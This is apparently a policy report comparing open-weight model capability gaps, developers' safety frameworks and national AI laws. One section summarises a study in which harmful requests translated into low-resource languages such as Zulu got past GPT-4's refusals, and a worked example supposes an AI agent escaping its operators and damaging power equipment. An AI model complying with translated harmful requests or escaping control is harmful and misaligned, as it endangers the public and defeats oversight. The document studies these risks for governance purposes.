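UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open models lag behind closed ones. The lag matters because nobody can withdraw an open model or monitor its use after release. During the lag, hospitals, banks and software companies can use the best closed models to fix their systems before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

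In July 2026 the institute estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

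DeepSeek's model did worse on the networks, falling short of an Anthropic model that was released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier for hacking. For long attacks, "four to seven months" therefore describes Zhipu's model better than DeepSeek's. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't always tell whether a model got stuck on a difficult hack or lost track of a long job.

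The estimate covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. It also predates any attempt to build an open model that matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances in April 2026. The institute made little effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other measurements give different results. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of abilities. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the general gap might be growing to as much as nine months, as the United States tightened access to chips and American companies got better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. But the same week, an Israeli security firm found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash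 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 did at least as well as models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm used its own agent software and included no Anthropic model, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier, but it suggests that a cheap open model can be good enough for a particular job.

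For someone with bad intentions, the gap may be smaller than any of these figures. The institutes switch off the public versions' filters when they measure what the American models can do. An ordinary user can't do that, and might get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Price also matters. The British institute estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

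Open release can still be worthwhile. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data abroad, a small company can adapt one cheaply, and some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. The British institute accepts these benefits. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. The committee also says that Americans use the models because they are cheap and good, and that no American open model competes at the same price. Both explanations may be true, since a company can release a model to win customers while its government sees a strategic advantage.

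Beijing could decide that the most capable models are too dangerous to release openly. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that some policy analysts expected Beijing to reconsider open releases as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. There was little sign of that by November, when the annual World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator co-hosts, made open source its main theme.

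### How much the two sides have converged

Singer argued in January 2025 that a consensus was forming among Chinese and Western developers. His best evidence is that the Chinese government often adopts an international idea by first launching a Chinese version of it, and that the industry alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this view, the commitments matter more as an early sign of regulation than as promises.

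A report by the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) programme says that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and be able to shut a system down. It also mentions postponing deployment. The 2024 commitments lack these elements. The report's listed contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi or Zhipu. The report says that it does not represent the position of any institution.

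AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether such steps amount to momentum or symbolism. The evidence suggests that the answer differs for researchers and companies. Chinese and Western researchers now name the same dangers and use some of the same tests. The companies have adopted much of the vocabulary, but outsiders can see little change in their conduct. Almost two years after the first 17 signed, the frameworks and dangerous-capability results that would show such a change have still not been published. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which similarly found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it.

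Western companies set a lower standard than this comparison implies. Five of the eight Seoul signatories without a safety framework are not Chinese, and several American companies have weakened their promises to stop. Chinese developers also have to pass government assessments before they launch a service to the public. A company that publishes nothing may therefore still have shown its work to regulators, though the assessments mostly concern content.

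A Chinese developer's actions before it releases a model's weights would be better evidence than another declaration, because stopping has no effect after the release. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before the date Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by. Moonshot could still have postponed the release if the results had been worse, but it had not said what result would make it wait.

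## Developers in Korea, Japan, the Gulf, India and Canada

Developers in Korea, Japan, the Gulf, India and Canada attract less attention than Chinese ones, partly because they are generally further from the frontier. Chinese models are now good enough that a release like Kimi K3's can worry foreign governments. Little of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, and Nolan reported in February 2026 that few companies elsewhere could compete with the two countries' best models. But a country's share of computing power is only a rough guide to how far behind any one company is, since a developer can rent machines abroad or start from a model someone else has trained.

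Governments often support a national developer to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the New Delhi summit that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that countries should build on American technology. The South Korean internet company Naver (2024) had proposed that countries work together on "safe sovereign AI", which would reflect each country's language and circumstances.

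### What they build and what they have signed

Five of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments come from Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. None of the 20 current signatories is Japanese or Indian. The table lists eight developers and the texts they have signed. The New Delhi column relies on a possibly incomplete list in *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. The last column uses METR's December 2025 counts.

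| Developer | Main AI work | Seoul | New Delhi | Paris | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver (Korea) | HyperCLOVA X models, search and shopping services | Yes | | | Yes |
| Samsung (Korea) | AI that runs on its devices | Yes | | | For on-device AI |
| LG (Korea) | EXAONE models | | | | |
| G42 (UAE) | Models and computing infrastructure | Yes | | | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Falcon open-weight models | Yes | | | |
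| Cohere (Canada) | Business models and open-weight multilingual models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sakana AI (Japan) | Models made by combining existing ones | | | Canadian list only | |
| Sarvam AI (India) | Models for 22 Indian languages | | Yes | | |

A company with a blank in the last column may still test its models. Of the four companies with a blank, only the Technology Innovation Institute had signed the Seoul commitment to publish a framework.

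Cohere's framework focuses on harms that its business customers might face or cause. According to METR, it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It has no capability thresholds.

### Naver's two frameworks

Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul summit. The framework dealt with two extreme risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse included using AI to develop biochemical weapons. In a blog post that August, Naver (2024) described HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model.

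Naver scheduled tests for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It suggested using training compute as an indicator of performance. The sixfold rise is therefore a reason to run a test, and the framework does not specify what test result would be alarming. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that capability thresholds are more directly linked to potential hazards than compute measurements are.

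For misuse, Naver sorted its systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

- If a general-purpose system had little need of safeguards, Naver would release it and monitor it.
- If a general-purpose system had a high need, Naver would withhold it until it had added more protection.
- If a special-purpose system had little need, Naver would open it only to authorised users.
- If a special-purpose system had a high need, Naver would not release it.

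Naver gave no rule for telling a low need from a high one, but it clearly intended some systems to stay unreleased.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, omits that option. Naver now assesses services instead of models. It considers whether a service operates in a sensitive area as defined by Korea's new AI law, how widely people will use it, and how much it could affect their lives, money or fair treatment. For the riskiest services, Naver promises an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. The new version drops loss of control, biochemical weapons, the three-month cycle and the sixfold trigger. Naver still decides whether each service meets its safety standards, so it could hold one back, but it no longer says in advance when it would.

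Naver explained that its services now combine several models, including some from other companies, and that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. This is a good reason to assess services. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. But Naver could have added service assessments and kept the old assessment. Its explanation does not cover why it dropped the extreme risks, which the Seoul commitments were about.

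Naver's internal organisation seems to have improved. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center, separate from the teams that run its services, and the board of directors makes the final decisions. Responsibilities are therefore clearer, but they cover a narrower set of dangers. METR's finding that Naver had conditions for halting deployment applies only to the 2024 version of its safety framework.

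### G42's framework beside OpenAI's

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, published its framework in February 2025 and is much closer to American practice. METR looks for nine elements in a framework, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for stopping. Six companies had all nine in December 2025, and G42 was the only one that was neither American nor American-owned. Naver's first framework had five and Cohere's had four. METR had helped G42 with its framework, so the high count is not surprising. The count also doesn't measure how good each element is.

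The table compares Naver's and G42's frameworks with Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in its comparison.

| | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | G42 | OpenAI, Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life, economic value or fair treatment | Biological threats; hacking | Biological and chemical threats; hacking; AI that improves itself |
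| Biological threshold | None | None | Helping a near-beginner develop a weapon, or helping to design far more damaging ones | "High": helping a novice create a known threat. "Critical": helping an expert create a new one, or doing all the work without people |
| Tests | Every three months or after a sixfold rise | Before and after a service's launch | Throughout a model's life | Designed to detect when a model reaches a threshold |
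| Consequence | Restrict, withhold or do not release | More assessment and safeguards | More safeguards, changes to the model, or limited release | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too |
| Oversight | Board of directors | Board of directors | Dedicated governance board | Management, which the board can overrule |

G42 and OpenAI describe almost the same biological danger. The main difference is that OpenAI measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so it cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that other AI models are just as helpful. METR's quotation from G42 includes no such date. A fixed baseline would matter even more for a company behind the frontier, because a stronger model is nearly always available for comparison.

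G42 covers fewer risks than OpenAI. In its public summary, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions, whereas Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* already covers harmful manipulation and a model's ability to act by stealth. G42 promises to develop safeguards for biological design tools (specialised models for working with biological data), but admits that there is less research to draw on.

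G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security against theft. According to its press release, G42 would add safeguards, modify a new model's behaviour or limit its deployment if tests suggested that the model was close to being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. At the second level of safeguards, it would filter users' requests and monitor the model in real time. At the third, it would release the model in phases and test it against simulated attackers. The summary describes the fourth level only as "maximum" protocols for high-stakes models.

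G42 considers releasing a model openly only at the first of its security levels, where it sees no significant security risk. This restriction goes beyond what G42 promised in the Seoul commitments.

Much of G42's framework was still a plan when G42 published it. The company gave itself six months to set up governance and basic security, and another six to expand red-teaming and monitoring. It also promised annual external reviews and a public transparency report. If the schedule began at publication, the first two phases should have ended by February 2026. The reviews and report would now be better evidence of G42's practices than the framework.

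### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group lists 11 participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with four Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. They made two voluntary promises:

- to study how people use AI in practice and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments can better understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
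- to improve how they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and local settings, especially in the global South.

The next summit is in June 2027, so outsiders will soon be able to check the first promise. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative.

Neither promise requires a company to stop anything. A developer could test its model in Hindi, find that the safeguards work badly and release it anyway. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control were urgent topics in the corridors but missing from the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

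Brakel's complaint is a fair description of the text, but testing in more languages is also relevant to the dangers he mentioned, because someone who wants help with an attack can choose which language to ask in.

### Why English safeguards can fail in other languages

A model learns to answer questions by training on enormous amounts of text in many languages. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples, mostly in English and a few other major languages. The model may therefore understand a dangerous request in Zulu without having learned to refuse it.

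For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English but about 53 per cent in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in several of these languages would have succeeded with 79 per cent of them.

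GPT-4 is old, and developers have had three years to respond, so failure rates may be much lower today. The researchers also measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer would have worked. Even so, a company that had tested GPT-4 only in English would have badly overestimated its safeguards. Attackers did not need to speak Zulu, because free software could translate both the question and the answer.

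Making better tests for other languages takes more than translation. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. A health test translated from English might leave out the questions Indian users would ask about it. The paper also cites Microsoft research which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests. Microsoft and a partner designed one test with Indian community health workers, and learned which terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

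Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil-society groups and universities, want independent researchers to do more of the testing. They point out that companies choose their own evaluators when they decide who gets access to a model. The New Delhi text leaves the testing to the companies. The Network of safety institutes, which has run tests in several languages, is one alternative.

Local developers have an advantage in testing models in their own languages. Naver has built public datasets for testing models in Korean, and in April 2024 it invited people to attack language models to test for seven kinds of harm, including bias, disinformation and help with cyberattacks. However, the datasets Naver names mostly cover bias and sensitive questions, so a model could do well on them and still explain in Korean how to make a weapon.

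### Whether frontier duties suit companies behind the frontier

Many of these companies could argue that the Seoul commitments hardly apply to them. The text announced by the UK government covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only matches the best of 2024 would not count today. A signatory would still be committed to publishing a safety framework, but it might have no current model to apply it to.

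There are good practical reasons for lighter duties. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, secure facilities and time, which cost a small company a much larger share of its budget than a large one. If anyone can already download a more capable model, a weaker one adds little to what an attacker can do. A company like Naver might also protect more people by checking its shopping and health services for fraud and bad advice than by looking for extreme abilities its models probably lack.

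The trouble is that "frontier" describes a model's rank, whereas danger depends on what the model can do. As the frontier advances, a model can become more dangerous every year and still stay behind it. Three things also let a small company get close to the frontier without training a leading model:

- **Open release.** A developer can download a strong open-weight model, which may be only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and build on it.
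- **Fine-tuning.** This is further training on a smaller set of data, which can add skills or weaken a model's refusals. A start-up could fine-tune Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on computer-security data for very little money and sell a capable hacking assistant.
- **Rented computing.** A company doesn't need to own a large data centre. G42 is a partner in a supercomputer project in India that will be open to universities, start-ups and smaller firms. Its framework summary deals with its own models and does not mention what customers might train on its machines.

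Someone who favors lighter duties could answer that an attacker can download GLM-5.2 directly, so the start-up has added no risk. This is convincing if the start-up has only changed the model's tone or improved its Korean, but less so if the new version is better at hacking or easier for a beginner to use. The argument also excuses every developer, since each can point to another model that is slightly less safe.

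Duties could instead increase with a model's abilities. Magic, a small American developer, promised to create detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. METR has a template for "pre-frontier" companies that calls for fuller testing once certain conditions no longer hold. A company could run cheap public tests on every model and pay for expert tests only when a model scored above a set level. The same rule could cover fine-tuned models, whoever trained the original. This would spare most small companies the heavy costs, although cheap tests may miss dangers that experts would find.

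### What these developers add to common rules

These companies can also connect groups that otherwise have little contact. Cohere is the only developer in the table that signed in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris. G42 worked with two Western safety organisations on its framework and with the American chip company Cerebras on the Indian supercomputer. During the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The network could give developers tests designed outside the richest countries.

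State ownership could make some rules easier to apply. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, and India's government funds BharatGen. A government can tell a developer it owns to publish a framework or delay a release without waiting for a new law. But ownership also weakens an outside check. The Seoul commitments list a company's home government among the trusted actors that should help set its thresholds and receive information the company cannot publish. A government is not very independent in that role if it owns the company and wants its model to succeed.

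Above all, these developers lack leverage. If Naver refused to release a dangerous model, users could turn to an American or Chinese one. Many of the companies also depend on foreign chips, and a developer that needs American hardware would find it hard to insist on rules that Washington opposes. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said in New Delhi that every organisation using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button", and the American restriction on Anthropic's models four months later showed why.

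## Whether national laws are moving towards the same requirements

The European Union has leverage that Naver and Mistral lack, because it can set conditions for selling AI to about 450 million people. Supporters of its AI Act prefer a law enforced by fines to voluntary promises, and they expect the Act to affect developers far outside Europe. A developer in California or Seoul that wants European customers has to meet the European standard, and may find it simplest to do so everywhere.

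If they are right, common rules could arise without a treaty, and without Washington or Beijing agreeing to anything.

### How European law could spread

In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of European law beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". Companies can spread the law by choosing to apply one standard worldwide, and governments can spread it by copying it.

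In Bradford's account, companies will extend a European rule to other markets only if five conditions hold. The European market has to be too large to give up, and the regulator has to have the expertise and will to enforce the rule. The rule has to be strict enough that a product that meets it is acceptable nearly everywhere else. Customers must not be able to escape it by moving. Making separate versions of the product has to cost more than making one.

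The last condition is the one AI may not meet. A company trains a model once, tests one set of weights for dangerous capabilities, and guards those weights against theft. If the EU requires better tests or security, users in Indonesia benefit too. But a company can easily vary its filters, labels and launch dates by country. In 2024, Meta released the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable European regulation for the exclusion.

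Copying by governments is easier to observe, and South Korea is the clearest case. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the country's AI Basic Act drew on international discussions, including the EU's act, and defines AI systems in terms similar to the EU's. The Korean act also imposes extra duties on AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. But it omits the EU's list of banned uses, and its computing threshold for advanced models matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, not the EU's lower one.

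New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced most of its text to follow California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the new version defines large developers by revenue instead of computing use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

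California modelled its law on industry practice. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, notes that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The EU's code for developers also builds on those frameworks. The similarity between EU and Californian requirements is therefore weak evidence that European law has spread, since both could have come from the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote first.

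### Who signed the European code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into detailed steps.

Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework before it puts a model on the market, and sorts risks into tiers by what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues explain that at least one tier has to lie beyond what current models can do. The developer also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds its highest tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare. It runs lighter evaluations between full ones at "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute.

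Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, and those that refuse must show this by other means.

By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, the German developer Aleph Alpha and some smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

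Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so its signing of the EU code is a useful test of whether law can succeed where the promise failed. Outsiders may not see the result, because the code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the European Commission but to publish a summary only where this helps to manage the risks. California requires companies to publish their frameworks.

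### Six sets of rules side by side

The table compares the main rules for advanced models. The EU column covers the act and the code, and the China column covers the Interim Measures for generative AI services, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and general rules on cybersecurity incidents. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Korea AI Basic Act | Japan AI Promotion Act | China |
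|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is caught | Developers of general-purpose models; extra duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup>; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | As California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety duties at 10<sup>26</sup> or more, if two further conditions apply | Developers and users of AI in general | Generative AI services open to the public |
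| Risks named | CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | CBRN, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | As California | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | 31 kinds, covering content, discrimination, commerce, personal rights and reliability |
| Documents | Safety framework, model report | Published framework, transparency report | As California, plus a disclosure statement | Safety results sent to the ministry | None | Registration, security assessment |
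| Testing | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | None | Before launch, with pass marks |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 7 days (draft) | None | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
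| In effect | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 | September 2025 | August 2023; standard from November 2025 |

The computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so some developers have duties in the EU but not in California. Korea's test also includes conditions other than computing power. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, reported that a model must reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a broad and serious risk to people's fundamental rights. A developer could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and still argue that the safety duties don't apply.

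A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may fall outside the rules. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat such a company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model for hacking or biology can take far less compute than that. California adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original training run, so its law might cover a company that makes a small change to a very large open model, although the definition of a developer is open to dispute.

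The fines also differ greatly. A developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, $1 million for a violation in California, and about $20,000 in Korea. Korea's fine applies to failures such as not notifying users or ignoring a ministerial order, so a company that neglected its safety duties might first receive an order to correct the problem.

### One model in four cities

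Suppose a Korean company with annual revenue of $800 million trains a model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It offers the model as a chatbot and as an agent in Seoul, Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai.

The model used three times as much computing power as South Korea's threshold. If it also meets the other two conditions, the company has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor for incidents. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft rules from September 2025 under which the company would send its results to the ministry within three months of confirmation, update them within a month of a major change or a new risk, and report annually after that. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) notes that the company also has to tell users in advance that they are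 using generative AI and label what it produces, whatever the model's size.

**Paris.** Training the model took 30 times the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training run will pass the threshold, which probably means before training starts. It also has to appoint a representative in the EU, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the weights. If it has signed the code, it also prepares a safety framework and a report on the model.

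In San Francisco, the company counts as a "large frontier developer" because its revenue is above $500 million. It publishes a framework and follows it. When it releases the model, it publishes a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. It also gives employees who handle safety risks an anonymous way to report problems.

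If the company's revenue were $400 million, California would require much less of it. Its transparency report could consist mainly of contact details, a release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would still have to report incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

China's measures have no computing threshold. A service that could influence public opinion must register and pass a security assessment before launch. Its provider has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A foreign company would probably also need a Chinese partner and a separate version of its service.

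The same evaluations could supply most of the evidence the company would need in Paris, San Francisco and Seoul. They would help much less in Shanghai, where it would need thousands of test questions about content that the other three governments don't regulate in this way.

Now suppose the model, working as an agent for electricity companies, escapes its operators' control in all four cities on the same night. It damages equipment beyond repair and injures several people, and more are in danger. The developer would face these deadlines, in order:

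1. **Four hours, Shanghai.** China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give a network operator at most four hours if the incident is serious enough. The electricity company, as an operator of critical infrastructure, would have one hour.
2. **24 hours, San Francisco.** Because people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.
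3. **Two days, Paris.** The code sets this limit for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that had not signed would have only the act's wording, which calls for a report "without undue delay".
4. **Seven days, Seoul.** This is the limit in the draft rules for a serious incident.
5. **15 days, San Francisco.** The developer also owes a report to the Office of Emergency Services.

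If the service also operated in New York after 1 January 2027, the developer would have to report there within 72 hours. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, while New York's runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York's rule makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation.

The laws differ more over incidents in which nobody is hurt. If a thief copied the model's weights, a signatory of the European code would have five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and by then the thief may have sold copies to many others.

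### How far the laws have converged

Zhang and colleagues see "emerging global convergence" around safety frameworks, and there is good evidence of it in the EU, California and New York. All three require developers to set out how they assess severe risks and what safeguards they will apply, and to report serious incidents. They name almost the same dangers, but only the EU code includes harmful manipulation. California and New York both define a catastrophe as a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

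This convergence is about procedure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and California can fine it for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides how much risk the framework allows. The European code gives the Commission more to examine and challenge but also leaves companies to propose their own risk tiers. None of the six governments has set a test result for weapons or loss of control at which a company must stop.

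New York's law goes slightly further than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A framework that satisfies California's law might not be detailed enough for New York's. New York also creates an office inside its financial regulator that can write further rules, charge developers for its costs and publish a list of registered developers.

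China is the hardest case to classify. Zhang and colleagues point out that its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, names weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks. The government's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance from September 2025 sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommends that providers prepare for them.

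But both September documents are guidance. China's binding rules mainly cover model outputs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules target content and security harms more than catastrophes. Their paper recommends that China adopt mandatory frameworks, a sign that Chinese law is still far from European or Californian law.

Unlike the other five systems, China can often stop a public service from launching until it has passed an assessment. The assessment can include numerical thresholds. A technical document from February 2024, which preceded the current standard, required a model to answer at least 90 per cent of sampled test questions acceptably and refuse at least 95 per cent of those it ought to refuse. If regulators added tests for help with weapons or hacking, China could quickly have the strictest of the six systems. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that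 Chinese AI governance tends to begin with soft rules and add harder rules later. They also cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that calls for a single AI law.

Japan chose a different approach. Its AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate when AI infringes people's rights and then offer guidance, but the act contains no fines. Officials rely on existing laws to punish harm.

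Most other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The Conference warns against treating the sample as a ranking, and its review could have missed arrangements that governments keep private. Still, the result suggests that laws like California's are unusual.

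### Delays and weak enforcement

The EU has delayed its main duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, by 16 months, to December 2027. The delay came in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It barely affects frontier safety, because the duties for general-purpose models were already in force. But it weakens the argument that European law spreads to other countries, because governments want to see a demanding law working before they copy it.

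Korea has begun applying its AI act cautiously. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the act's duties but promised to enforce them flexibly. For at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies except in cases of serious harm, such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials might extend this period depending on how international standards develop. A European delay could therefore encourage Korea to extend it.

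The Korean rules on advanced models were still incomplete on 24 August 2026. The ministry had issued safety guidelines on the day the act took effect, but the notice that sets out how companies must meet their safety duties was still a draft. That day the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the wider law. The seven-day deadline in the worked example could still change.

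Korea's recent amendments mostly promote AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes changes due in July 2026 that encourage public bodies to buy and use AI. The changes also require the government to consider the difficulties that more groups, such as jobseekers, farmers and fishers, have in using AI.

American state laws are also vulnerable because Congress could override them, and SB 53, under its own terms, gives way to federal law. The president's December 2025 order against state AI laws generally can't override them by itself, according to Zhang and colleagues, and his June 2026 order sets up only voluntary arrangements. If Congress replaced the state laws with a similar federal one, the United States would have a single standard that other countries could copy. If it removed them without a replacement, the two laws most like Europe's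 would disappear.

There is little enforcement to compare so far, so the laws are better evidence of what legislators want than of what developers do. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's act is not yet in force. Starting in 2027, California will publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York will follow in 2028.

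### What the standards bodies have finished

Legislators often leave the details to technical standards, which several countries can adopt without passing identical laws. California and New York both require covered companies to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. However, the standards finished so far contain little about frontier models.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have completed a useful set of standards on AI management. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the second of which gives guidance on managing risk. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of the auditors who certify companies. None of the four contains a common test for whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, so a company can meet them all without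 such a test.

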